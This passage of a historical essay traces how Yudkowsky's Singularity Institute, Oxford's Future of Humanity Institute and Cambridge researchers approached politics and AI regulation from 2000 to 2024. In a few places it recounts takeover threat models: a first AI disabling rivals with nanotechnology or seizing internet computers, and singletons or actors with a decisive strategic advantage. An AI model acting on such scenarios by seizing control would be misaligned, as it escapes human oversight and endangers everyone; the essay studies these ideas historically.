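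Yudkowsky's distrust of the state, however, predated his technical case against regulation. In January 2000, months before he began to write about friendliness, he was advising supporters to evade any rules. He objected then that regulation would slow the race against nanotechnology, and by 2001 that officials would enforce the wrong theory. Since his conclusion stayed the same while his reasons changed, it probably rested on something else too, and the obvious candidate is the libertarian background he himself described. That background also shows in where he placed the burden of proof. He required Hibbard to supply an enforceable rule, while conceding in the same exchange that his own theory was "confessedly incomplete".

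However, the distrust eventually gave way. *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a copy of his Wikipedia article, includes his 2023 call for a moratorium on advanced AI, which he was willing to see governments enforce by bombing a rogue data centre. That position is incompatible with most libertarian principles, but it could easily follow from a judgment about which course was least likely to kill everyone.

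## The Singularity Institute and politics, 2006 to 2013

On 2 February 2005 the Singularity Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The move brought it close to the technology investors Yudkowsky had counted on in 2000, but across the country from Washington. Over the next eight years it built up a following of readers, donors and volunteers, but aimed hardly any of its work at governments.

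### Summits, donors and recruits

Tyler Emerson, executive director from 2004 until early 2009, launched the Singularity Summit, a yearly public conference on the future of AI. The first was a one-day event at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. Six more followed by 2012, two in New York and the rest in the Bay Area. Bailey (2007) reported in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, an article for the libertarian magazine Reason, that about 600 people attended the second, in September 2007. Among the speakers, Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, doubted that progress in general was accelerating, while the AI entrepreneur Peter Voss thought human-level machines would probably arrive within five years. The speakers Bailey named were scientists, entrepreneurs, a sociologist and a foundation executive, with no legislators or officials.

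Peter Thiel joined the institute's board of advisers on 13 February 2006, during a fundraising drive in which he matched other people's gifts. He supported the institute for years, and in 2010 the founders of the AI company DeepMind met him through the Summit. In a 2009 essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Thiel wrote that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible, and urged libertarians to escape politics through new technology. Yudkowsky's opposition to regulation predated Thiel's money by at least five years, so the money cannot have caused it, though it may have removed a reason for him to reconsider.

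The institute worked with small sums of money. In November 2009 it discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803, which was more than Thiel had offered to match in 2005–06. In the winter of 2010–11, Jaan Tallinn and another donor, Edwin Evans, matched up to $125,000 in donations.

The institute recruited mostly through writing. In April 2003 Yudkowsky had told supporters that it needed bright programmers and that he planned to attract them with a book on rationality. From late 2006 he wrote much of that material as posts on Overcoming Bias. The posts, known as the Sequences, cover how to weigh evidence, how human judgment goes wrong, and why a superhuman AI would not be kind by default. In February 2009 he set up LessWrong as a community blog. From that year the Visiting Fellows programme brought volunteers to the institute for several weeks, and many of them had first heard of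 the institute on LessWrong. At least four of the major donors of 2013 first encountered it through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, which he began publishing in 2010.

People could rise quickly in such a small office. Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November. In 2012 the institute's training group became the Center for Applied Rationality, which ran workshops on reasoning. All this probably selected for people who enjoyed arguing about probability and decision theory online. People skilled at drafting bills or maintaining coalitions were much less likely to come across the institute or see what they could do there.

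### Unanimous, majoritarian and local strategies

Yudkowsky's most careful argument about politics in these years is in the chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". He had a draft ready by 31 August 2006 (Yudkowsky, 2006), and the final version appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He sorted risk-reduction strategies by how many people have to cooperate.

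A unanimous strategy fails if a single person or small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs the cooperation of most members of a large existing group, such as a legislature, an electorate or the countries in the United Nations. A local strategy needs only enough will, talent and money in one place to complete a particular task.

He dismissed unanimous strategies as unworkable but thought majoritarian ones sometimes work "if you have decades in which to do your work". A movement has to grow from its first few supporters into a recognised force in public policy and then defeat its opponents, and much depends on luck and on whether the public is already willing to listen. He warned that history books mostly cover the movements that had an effect, though far more came to nothing. The organisation did not publish its own historical case studies until 2015. He wrote that anyone unwilling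 to spend a whole life on such a campaign should not bother, and that one life would not be enough. He considered raising $100 million hard too, but vastly easier than changing world politics.

The comparison is reasonable within limits, although $100 million was a thousand times what Thiel had offered to match. The institute could not afford either course, but a small project can at least start with the people it has, while a strategy that depends on majority support achieves nothing until it wins that support.

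Cost does not settle which strategy would succeed. Yudkowsky argued that this depends on facts about AI that nobody gets to choose:

| What turns out to be true of powerful AI | Strategy that could work |
|---|---|
| The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe alone, and a majority of friendly AIs can protect people from a few unfriendly ones | Majoritarian |
| The first AI cannot cause a global catastrophe alone, and one friendly AI working with human institutions can hold off any number of unfriendly ones | Local, and fairly easy |
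| The first AI past some threshold can wipe out humanity if unfriendly, or protect it from later AIs if friendly | Local, and extremely difficult |
| One AI can destroy humanity in spite of the friendly ones, and no AI can stop people from building more | Unanimous, and so hopeless |

He thought legislation could be useful under the majoritarian conditions. A law could require researchers to publish their plans for keeping an AI friendly, or penalise those whose AIs did damage. Such a law might be enough even if it did not prevent every mistake. He had viewed regulation less favourably in 2001 and in his 2003 dispute with Hibbard.

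He expected the third case, though, which he called a first-mover effect. An AI might improve itself to superintelligence within weeks and become too powerful to oppose before any rival's own improvement took off. Or two projects might stay almost level until one solved protein folding three days ahead of the other, built nanotechnology six hours ahead, and used it to disable its competitor. Or the first AI to take over the computers on the internet might keep later AIs off them.

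His case for a sudden jump rested partly on a comparison with nuclear chain reactions. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to 0.9994 further improvements, the process dies out, but at 1.0006 it keeps growing. A tiny change in ability could separate a program that stalls from one that passes human intelligence. He also pointed out that the gap between a dull person and Einstein is small on the scale of possible minds, so an improving AI might cross it almost unnoticed. He admitted that he had no confirmed theory for calculating any of this, and said it was his current opinion that sharp jumps were likely.

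He told readers who thought the jump improbable that an AI designed to stay friendly through a sudden jump in intelligence should also stay friendly through a slow climb, just as a bridge built for trucks will also carry cars. If no jump came, he argued, the institute could switch to a strategy of making most AIs friendly, and the technical work would still be useful.

The weakness in this argument is that a group cannot switch to politics quickly. Technical work may carry over from one scenario to the other, but political work has to be done before it is needed, and by Yudkowsky's own account it takes decades. A group that waits to learn which scenario it faces will start its movement at about the time it needs one. His reasoning supports putting most of a small budget into research, but it supports putting nothing into politics only if the chance of a slow climb is close to zero, which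 he never claimed.

Yudkowsky applied the same scheme to technology policy. Speeding up a desirable technology is a local strategy, slowing a dangerous one is majoritarian, and halting one tends to require unanimity. The claim about unanimity holds if any small group can build the technology. So far the most capable AI systems have required enormous data centres, so a halt would need the agreement of far fewer parties. Yudkowsky also argued that cheaper computing keeps lowering the skill needed to build an AI. That would limit how long an agreement could last, but it does not show that nobody could make one.

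### "Politics is the Mind-Killer"

The institute's readers also had a slogan about politics, "politics is the mind-killer", from the title of an essay by Yudkowsky (2007). In the essay, which LessWrong's 2011 rerun dates to 18 February 2007, he advised people who write about rationality or science to avoid examples from current politics if they could. He argued that in the small groups in which humans evolved, being on the wrong side of a dispute could get a person killed. As a result, he wrote, people still treat arguments as soldiers and support every one on their own side, because criticising one feels like betraying an ally. He called this evolutionary explanation obvious and cited no studies for it.

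His main example was a standard AI puzzle about reasoning with exceptions. Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, so was Nixon a pacifist? Yudkowsky asked what anyone gained by choosing this case, apart from distracting students and making Republicans feel unwelcome in AI courses. He suggested that writers making a point about politics itself could use Louis XVI and the French Revolution. If their subject was the attempt to ban evolution from schools, he thought they should discuss it, but without blaming the whole Republican Party, because some readers may be Republicans who blame a few rogues.

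Yudkowsky's advice was about teaching and manners. He called politics an important domain to which people should individually apply their rationality, and wrote, "I'm not saying that I think we should be apolitical". He did not discuss whether a charity should brief officials or support a bill.

Many readers remembered a broader claim. In a LessWrong thread of October 2011, *It was actually Lesswrong which made me realize politics is mostly bunk*, one commenter credited "the Lesswrong community's attitude that politics is mostly bunk" with changing their mind. Another objected that courts also rely on opposing sides presenting filtered evidence, so a consistent community would have to call law a mind-killer too and stop discussing murder trials. The phrase also spread beyond the site. A LessWrong post, *EY "Politics is the Mind Killer" sighting at Washington Examiner and Reason.com*, quotes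 the columnist Gene Healy using it to explain why politics makes people worse, a claim about politics as such that a libertarian would find congenial.

The norm always had critics. One member published "'Politics is the mind-killer' is the mind-killer" in January 2012, and others read the slogan narrowly, as a warning about party allegiance that left political principles open to debate. Still, the norm suited a community that already doubted whether governments could help, and it gave people a respectable reason to avoid politics. It also obscured the political questions in Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which has to settle whose wishes count and how to weigh them when they conflict.

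### James Hughes at the 2007 Summit

Seven months after the essay appeared, James Hughes, the social-democratic transhumanist, argued for the opposite approach at the Summit in San Francisco. In *Waiting for the Great Leap…Forward?* (Hughes, 2007), he introduced himself as someone from bioethics, politics and public policy, and added, "Apparently some of you hate that, I've just heard." He wanted transhumanists to "come in from the cold, from the futurist fringes" and start to influence policy.

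Hughes shared two of the institute's main premises, that machines more intelligent than people were likely and that they would be very dangerous. He thought Friendly AI was a good project but doubted it would be enough, because a mind that could edit its own motives might drift from those its makers gave it. He also thought the institute's supporters shared a habit of thought with religious millennialists, who expect a sudden perfect age. He said they would admit that the Singularity might kill everyone, then insist on going full speed ahead because they would make sure the AI was friendly. By contrast, he thought people who feared nuclear war and worked on arms control, diplomacy and international policing were engaging seriously with the problem. He called it magical thinking to expect "three guys in their shorts in some AI computer lab" to solve all the world's problems.

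Hughes's example of a present danger was the Storm worm, which had infected up to two million computers and attacked researchers who tried to examine it. (Bailey's article gives the figure as over 50 million, apparently because Bailey confused it with the 56 million infected messages that Hughes reported for a single day.) Hughes thought dangerous AI might evolve from such software without anyone designing it. He wanted the Summit's audience to talk to computer-security agencies and to the officials behind the Wassenaar Arrangement, a 1996 agreement under which some forty countries restrict exports of arms and of sensitive technologies such as supercomputers. He pointed out that the Human Genome Project had set aside 5% of its funding for ethical, legal and social questions, and said an international AI programme could do the same.

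Towards the end he proposed licences for people who use advanced AI, similar to driving licences, and suggested that perhaps only governments should own the most powerful systems, as with nuclear weapons. He added that some technology might need to be banned, and that delaying the Singularity might sometimes be better than dying.

There is little evidence of how the audience took the proposal. The remark about people who hated policy comes from Hughes, who reported it at second hand before he had presented his case. The institute had invited him and put a recording of the talk on its website, so it was hardly suppressing the argument. Bailey rejected government ownership. He wrote that governments could themselves be "not-so-smart superhuman psychopaths", and that nobody could permanently stop human psychopaths from building AIs in secret. He concluded that everyone should hope for and support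 the institute's efforts to build a friendly one first. This is very close to Yudkowsky's reasoning in 2001, but Bailey was a journalist at a libertarian magazine, so it is better evidence of the local strategy's appeal to libertarians than of what the 600 people in the hall thought.

Hughes's proposals were also uneven. Licences and export controls work only if officials can tell which systems are dangerous, and he offered no test for this. He conceded that a police force able to catch rogue AIs would probably need powerful AIs of its own. But he had identified the gap in the bridge argument. If dangerous software could emerge gradually and in many places, one well-designed AI in one laboratory was a poor defence. The institutions that could respond already existed, but the people in the room were not talking to them.

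### Fun Theory and the limits of diplomacy

Hughes had mocked the expectation that a friendly AI would hand out manna from heaven. Yudkowsky disliked that picture too. In December 2008 and January 2009 he wrote a series of posts on what he called Fun Theory, which asks what would make a very long life in a world without scarcity worth living. George Orwell had complained that nobody would want to live in writers' utopias. Yudkowsky answered that a good future would need real challenges, new things to learn and control over one's own life, as well as an end to suffering.

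Two of the posts concern who should be in charge. In "Amputation of Destiny" he criticised Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which humans live in comfort while vastly more intelligent machines make the important decisions. In "Free to Optimize" he suggested that an AI might do better to change the background rules of life than to fix each person's problems, because constant rescue would leave people with nothing of their own to achieve. He took the humanist commitment more seriously in these posts than in the Sysop Scenario, but only for the period after a superhuman AI has arrived. Fun Theory does not address who should decide whether to build such an AI, and on what terms, which is a question for ordinary politics.

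Yudkowsky connected the utopian hope to strategy more directly in the conclusion of his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's book. He reasoned that to survive for a million years, a species must reduce every yearly risk of extinction almost to zero, and that human institutions had never been that competent. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided nuclear war for decades, but they had close calls such as the Cuban Missile Crisis. If future minds were the same mixture of foolishness and wisdom as past ones, humanity might last another century but not a million years. He suspected that the real alternatives were "becoming smarter or becoming extinct".

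On this view, even excellent diplomacy only delays the end, and only a better mind can prevent it permanently. This belief may be the clearest example of how the founding ideals turned people away from politics, because it does not depend on any dislike of the state. But it is a weak reason to neglect diplomacy. A century's delay would be extremely valuable to people who think they must build the most difficult machine in history correctly on the first attempt.

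### The case against a treaty

By 2010 the institute had a short official answer to Joy and others who wanted worldwide restrictions on AI. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) replied that an AI smarter than humans could help eradicate disease, avert nuclear risks and let people live richer lives. They argued that these benefits, and the advantage AI would give a competitor, "would make a restrictive global treaty difficult to enforce". They gave this as the reason for concentrating on Friendly AI.

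The paper's one-sentence argument is that countries would want to cheat. This is surely true, but it leaves out how likely they would be to get away with it. That depends a good deal on another of the paper's assumptions. The institute suspected that AI was "primarily a software problem that will require new insight", and an insight in somebody's head is very hard to inspect. A treaty on large computing facilities would have been easier to check, but only if AI required such facilities. The paper's phrase "difficult to enforce" is also weaker than the claim in the 2008 chapter that a halt tended to be impossible, and it describes most arms control agreements that countries have signed.

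Elsewhere in the paper, Yudkowsky and his colleagues sounded less distant from politics. They wrote that society as a whole ultimately has to deal with major technological risks, and listed international cooperation as one of the research programmes they hoped to start. They feared an arms race in which the competitor most willing to sacrifice safety for speed might win, and cited a 2009 paper on arms control by Carl Shulman, one of the institute's visiting fellows. They added that the institute was too small to do all the research itself. So by 2010 the institute considered cooperation between states worth studying, but nobody there was trying to bring it about.

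They also warned that the first human-level AI might become superintelligent faster than policymakers could develop safety measures. The institute took this as a reason to work on the AI itself, though it is at least as good a reason to get policymakers started early.

### The sale of the Summit and the new name

Muehlhauser wanted a more professional organisation with a narrower purpose. In a question-and-answer series in 2011 and 2012, he argued that the institute could contribute most by developing the basic theory of safe AI, and should move away from promoting the Singularity in general. The institute also came under outside pressure in May 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique on LessWrong that questioned whether its speculative work was producing results. The institute's strategic thinking had changed less than its management,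 and the LessWrong series *AI Risk and Opportunity* still listed Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter among its core readings.

On 6 December 2012 Singularity University, a Silicon Valley organisation that teaches executives and entrepreneurs about new technologies, announced that it had bought the Summit. Supporters such as Joshua Fox praised the sale because it would let the institute concentrate on research, while others feared that the event would focus less on the long term under its new owner. On 30 January 2013 the Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Muehlhauser said it had agreed to the change as part of the sale, so that people would not confuse it with Singularity University. He added that the new name described its work better.

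The new name was better suited to dealing with government, though neither reason for the change concerned government, because it dropped a word that many officials and academics associated with science fiction. In the same year, MIRI revised its mission statement to add a promise to "advise researchers, leaders, and laypeople around the world", which no earlier version had included. MIRI would still build a smarter-than-human intelligence itself, as its founders had originally planned, but only "as necessary".

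## Oxford and Cambridge: advice to governments, 2003 to 2024

In 2014, a year after MIRI first promised to advise leaders, Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford wrote a chapter on existential risk for the annual report of the British government's chief scientific adviser. FHI shared much of the Singularity Institute's outlook and had ties to some of the same people. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Anders Sandberg, one of Bostrom's first hires, was a fellow Extropian. Robin Hanson of Overcoming Bias was an FHI research associate, and Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks.

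Unlike Thiel, who backed the Singularity Institute, FHI's backer wanted the institute's research to influence policy. In 2005 James Martin, an information technology entrepreneur, gave Oxford over £70 million, a small part of which paid for FHI. In the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls that the Oxford school set up with Martin's money wanted research that could answer the question "so what?" and was happy to support policy outreach anywhere in the world. The school supplied about 60% of FHI's funds up to 2016.

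Martin's money is only part of the explanation, because Bostrom saw a role for states before he received it. In his 2002 article on existential risk, he called for a framework for international action. He also argued that, as a last resort, a powerful country or coalition might have to act pre-emptively, without waiting for international agreement, against a state whose technology endangered everyone. Martin's gift and Oxford's name later gave him a way to reach officials.

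### "Astronomical Waste"

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives humanity forgoes by waiting to settle space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. He supposed that computers powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10^17 operations a second. The supercluster could then run 10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38 minds at once. Each century of delay would mean about 10^38 fewer lives, or roughly 10^29 fewer for each second. If people stayed biological and each star supported ten billion of them, each second of delay would still mean more than ten trillion fewer lives.

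Bostrom concluded that safety matters more than speed, even though these numbers seem to favour haste, which Yudkowsky had advised in 2000. His reason was that a delay loses only a small fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If a settled supercluster would last a billion years and produce value at a steady rate, a delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of the total, and raising the chance of ever getting there by one percentage point would gain the same amount. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom put the value of that one point at a delay of "over 10 million years". By the same reasoning, a ten-year pause would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by a millionth of a percentage point.

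Bostrom's arithmetic removes one of the transhumanists' main objections to regulation, that it would slow technology down. A government could delay a technology for decades with almost no loss of value on Bostrom's scale, provided that the delay made people even slightly safer and did not become permanent. The arithmetic does not show whether regulation does make people safer.

The conclusion also depends on whose lives count. Some utilitarians care only about people who exist or will exist anyway, so they do not count a life that never begins as a loss. For them, Bostrom wrote, sudden extinction would cut an average of perhaps 40 years from each of six billion lives. He considered that loss similar in scale to those from poverty, hunger and disease, which would make reducing the risk "very important" but not the only priority. If people now alive might survive to enjoy the settled galaxies,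 how soon that happens matters again, because these utilitarians would have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk that those people die of old age first.

Governments answer to living voters, so most officials are probably closer to this second view. They would still have good reason to work on extinction risks, since six billion early deaths would be terrible by any standard. But they would have no reason to put everything else aside, as Bostrom thought utilitarians should.

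### Acceptable outcomes and the singleton

In 2002 Bostrom had advised altruists to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He called this rule of thumb "maxipok". A state that followed it would judge each policy mainly by its effect on that probability, and would give much less weight to economic growth, national advantage and even terrible disasters from which humanity would recover. The rule is also fairly permissive, since a harsh regime would prevent an okay outcome only if it were permanent.

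Bostrom's idea of the singleton, from a 2006 paper, concerns who could enforce such a priority. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent threats to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, and Yudkowsky's Sysop would qualify. Bostrom thought the right kind of singleton could end arms races and solve other problems that arise when nobody can make rivals cooperate. But if a singleton goes wrong, no outside power remains to correct it.

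"Letter from Utopia", which Bostrom published in 2008, explains the purpose of these efforts. A being from a possible future writes to a person living today, describes a life of unimaginable joy, and asks for help in coming into existence. This would require transforming the length of life, the power of the mind and the capacity for well-being. The letter doesn't discuss politics, but it shows what Bostrom thought a government could destroy. In 2013 he wrote that permanently ruling out such a change in human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe. On this reasoning, a state could delay the technology for a very long time but should never rule it out permanently.

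### Policy for a superintelligent future

FHI came closest to a theory of government for advanced AI in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2016), a paper by Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn. They assumed that machines far more intelligent than people might arrive this century, and asked what governments and other powerful actors should want if so. They tried to say how this prospect should change the priorities of someone who already had a political ideology, without arguing for one themselves.

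They compared their method to a vector field, which assigns an arrow to every point in a space. The points are political positions, and each arrow shows which way a position should shift. Suppose a government gives economic equality an importance *X* today. If the arrival of superintelligence creates special circumstances *Y*, the government should then give equality an importance *f*~Y~(*X*). In the simplest case, *f* adds the same amount to every *X*, so socialists and conservatives would both care more about equality but still disagree with each other. The method is useful only if the arrows follow a pattern. If every ideology needed its own unrelated adjustment, *f* would be "nothing more than a lookup table".

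The paper grouped its recommended shifts under efficiency, allocation, population and process. Under efficiency, it recommended progress soon enough to benefit people now living, serious work on safety, and avoiding races in which developers skimp on testing to finish first. Under allocation, it argued that everyone should receive some of the gains because everyone would bear the risk, which turned the cosmopolitan commitment into advice that a finance minister could in principle follow.

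The advice on coordination is more troubling. It included a recommendation for more research into global governance and the possibility of world government, and a suggestion to favour paths that "empower some actor with a decisive strategic advantage". That actor could use the advantage to stabilise the world if cooperation was about to fail, perhaps by taking central control of a dangerous technology or by monitoring everyone closely enough to stop an attack in time.

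They had a test meant to exclude selfish advice. If special circumstances gave two rivals more reason to harm each other, advising both to act on it would mean advising everyone to attack more, which nobody wants, so they left such recommendations out. The passage about a decisive advantage passes this test only because it does not name the actor. Two rival governments could each decide that they were the right actor, and the advice would then encourage the race that the authors hoped to prevent.

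### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Bostrom discussed surveillance and global government in more depth in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", published in the journal *Global Policy* in 2019. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly all the balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but nobody knows whether the urn contains a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example was a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon at home from common materials. If one person in a million wanted to use such a weapon, a city of ten million would have ten such people.

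The hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves what Bostrom called its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent crimes that a few people are determined to commit, the world cannot reliably solve its global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that almost any act will appeal to somebody. He considered restricting technology and changing people's motives, but doubted that either would be enough. He argued that much stronger preventive policing and effective global governance would together protect against most of the dangers he described.

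He illustrated what such policing might require by imagining everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones. Computers would check the recordings and pass them to human monitors where necessary. The tag's name suggests that he expected readers to find the idea repellent. He estimated that the system would cost less than 1% of world output.

He claimed only that nobody could be confident the hypothesis was false. Even if it were true, he wrote, that would be a reason to build such powers, but other reasons might outweigh it, including the danger that a tyrant would use them. He warned that even a surveillance system held in reserve creates a risk, because somebody may switch it on.

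Many readers still took Bostrom's paper as a proposal. Cremer and Kemp (2021) wrote in *Democratising Risk* that he argued for the need for "extreme, ubiquitous surveillance". Both worked in the field, Carla Zoe Cremer at FHI and Luke Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. In a footnote they accepted that some people read the paper as speculation about a hypothetical case, but replied that Bostrom had published it in a policy journal, discussed its implications for policy and promoted it in a TED talk with over 2.5 million views. Their summary leaves out his conditions, and listeners to the talk may well forget them too while remembering the surveillance collar. But Cremer and Kemp were right that he had not meant the paper as a philosophical puzzle.

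### Briefs for British and Finnish officials

Oxford researchers' papers for governments were much tamer. In a 2014 brief, *Unprecedented Technological Risks*, Beckstead, Bostrom, Ord and others warned about synthetic biology, geoengineering, distributed manufacturing and AI. The Global Priorities Project, a joint venture of FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism, then held a workshop with Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, and a report, *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance*, followed in 2017.

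The report for Finland described the reduction of existential risk as a global public good. Every country benefits when one country makes the world safer, so each has a reason to leave the work and expense to others. An official can accept this standard economic argument without giving weight to 10^38 potential simulated minds. The main recommendations were rules for research on geoengineering, international exercises for a severe engineered pandemic, and more diplomatic attention to existential risk in general. None of them depended on a belief in superintelligence or required a singleton.

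This gap between the philosophy and the briefs more likely arose because the researchers chose steps that both they and officials supported, as most advisers do, than because they hid their real aims. Their access therefore proves little about support for their larger ideas, since a diplomat could welcome a pandemic exercise without accepting their views about the far future.

### Martin Rees and the Cambridge centre

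FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became the founding executive director of the Cambridge centre. Its best route to government was its co-founder Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a former president of the Royal Society, who had sat in the House of Lords since 2005. He had also campaigned against nuclear arms with other scientists through Pugwash. In his 2003 book *Our Final Century*, he had given civilisation only even odds of reaching 2100 without a severe setback. Rees could raise extinction in Parliament as an established public figure, which no one at the Singularity Institute could have done.

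Around 2017, Cambridge students started the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations with help from the centre's researchers, and Rees supported it in the Lords. These groups bring together members of both Houses from several parties to hold meetings and publish reports, but have no legislative power. Another peer, John Bird, introduced a private member's bill that would have required public bodies to consider future generations, but it never became law.

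In 2021 the Oxford and Cambridge researchers wrote *Future Proof*, a report on Britain's resilience to extreme risks, with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. *Future Proof* recommended that the government appoint a chief risk officer, and in December of that year a Lords committee that included Rees did the same. The government did not create the post, but in its resilience plan of December 2022 it announced a new Head of Resilience.

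### What can be shown to have changed

That appointment is one of the few institutional changes that resemble something the researchers asked for, but it is unclear whether their advice led to it. Britain had just been through a pandemic and might have reorganised its planning anyway.

Most of the other evidence shows only that people in power listened. Sandberg names eight FHI researchers who presented to the British Parliament, and says several junior staff worked in government for a time. Ord advised the UN Secretary-General's office and contributed to the UN's 2020 Human Development Report. The Paymaster General, a government minister, mentioned *Future Proof* favourably in a speech. Sandberg warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete, and it may overstate at least one item. He writes that Bostrom addressed the General Assembly in 2015, but Ough describes a briefing to a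 UN committee, which is more likely.

The most famous case is Prime Minister Boris Johnson's speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2021. Johnson quoted Ord's book *The Precipice*, using an image from it to argue for action on climate change, which was already a priority of his. Ord had put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 1,000 from climate change and 1 in 10 from AI.

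FHI's work on COVID-19 was more directly useful. Its researchers set up a forecasting project that provided analysis to officials from several governments and drew 10,000 users a day, but nobody has shown which decisions it altered. At most, the record shows that FHI and the Cambridge centre made existential risk a respectable subject in a few offices in London and at the UN. That took roughly fifteen years, which fits Yudkowsky's warning that political work is slow, though it took far less than the lifetimes he had predicted.

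### "Democratising Risk"

Cremer and Kemp thought this growing influence was itself dangerous. They used the term "techno-utopian approach" for a combination of transhumanism, a strong form of longtermism, and total utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most total well-being. They considered it the field's founding approach and by far the most influential.

They objected first that few people hold these beliefs. In a survey of philosophers, only 23.6% favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% were men. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because no ethical theory had the support of most philosophers, so the same objection would apply to all of them, and the second survey covered members of a transhumanist association rather than FHI staff.

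Their example about definitions is better. In it, humanity lives sustainably and fairly for a billion years but never makes another major technological advance. Bostrom's definition treats a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe, so it puts this future in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, though many people would be very happy with it. A government that accepts advice to reduce "existential risk" may not realise that the term covers such a future.

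Cremer and Kemp also questioned the field's advice on AI. Ord considered AI the greatest existential risk of the next century, yet he recommended research on making it safe and did not propose to delay or stop it. *Future Proof* repeated this advice to the British government. Researchers in the field often argued that nobody could halt a useful technology, but the field was willing to ban dangerous experiments on viruses. Cremer and Kemp suspected that it treated the two differently because AI is central to the techno-utopian future people wanted and enhanced viruses are not. They cited the 1976 convention against the hostile use of weather modification as a sign that states can give up a technology with military uses.

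Motive is only one possible explanation for why the researchers did not propose a ban on AI. In 2021 companies earned money from AI, or hoped to, while hardly anyone earned money from making viruses more dangerous. A ban on AI would therefore have met far stronger opposition than a ban on that virus research, even if nobody had hoped for utopia. Still, the researchers should have given governments a fuller explanation, because they had told them which risk was largest without listing the most obvious remedy.

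Cremer and Kemp proposed studying extinction separately from the question of which futures are best, bringing in people with other values, and letting the public deliberate on the field's policy proposals. They noted that billionaires paid for much of the research and that most of it took place in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area. In a post about the paper's reception, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (Cremer, 2021), Cremer wrote that the two had lost friends, collaborators and mentors. She reported disputes over whether they should publish at all and whether effective altruist funders would stop supporting them and their institutions if they did.

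Some effective altruists replied that their movement was unusually open to criticism. Others agreed that the public should have a say in government but not in philanthropy, because donors who needed majority approval could never back a neglected cause or a project that would probably fail. That argument is a fair defence of how the field chose its research topics, but it is less convincing once the research becomes advice to a state, because the people who would live under the policy have not been consulted.

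Bostrom gave another reply in his 2003 paper, arguing that his conclusion did not need strict utilitarianism, since anyone who values friendship, beauty or noble character should also want a future with a great deal of them. But his argument required that each person's welfare count just as much however many others were happy, and that future goods count as much, or nearly as much, as present ones. Plenty of voters would reject both conditions and still oppose extinction, which is why Cremer and Kemp wanted advice on preventing it not to depend on those conditions.

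### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

By the time *Democratising Risk* appeared, FHI was already shrinking. It had grown to about 40 staff, helped by a £13.3 million grant in 2018 from Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, and a large part of the grant went unspent. The Governance of AI programme left the university in 2021. Late in 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

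In a notice on its website, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*, FHI blamed its closure on "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Sandberg wrote of "gradual suffocation". Staff had invented a unit called "the Oxford", the work of reading and writing 308 emails, which was how much it took to get one small grant into their account after both the funder and the university had approved it. The delays also damaged policy work. Jan Kulveit, who led the COVID-19 forecasts, wanted to extend them worldwide and had been offered a donation, but Ough reports that accepting it through the university proved too difficult.

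FHI had contributed to its own trouble. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that during his time there it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". When Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021, he told Bostrom that he had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg admits that the institute invested too little in university politics and several times misjudged how its messages would sound to others at Oxford. These failures are surprising in people who advised governments on cooperation, but they are consistent with the institute's preference for ideas over procedure.

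In January 2023 Bostrom published an email he had sent to the Extropians' list in 1996, along with an apology. In the email he had used a racial slur and asserted that black people were less intelligent than white people. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, then told him in August that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. According to Bostrom, the university said that the email had nothing to do with FHI's closure and that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute.

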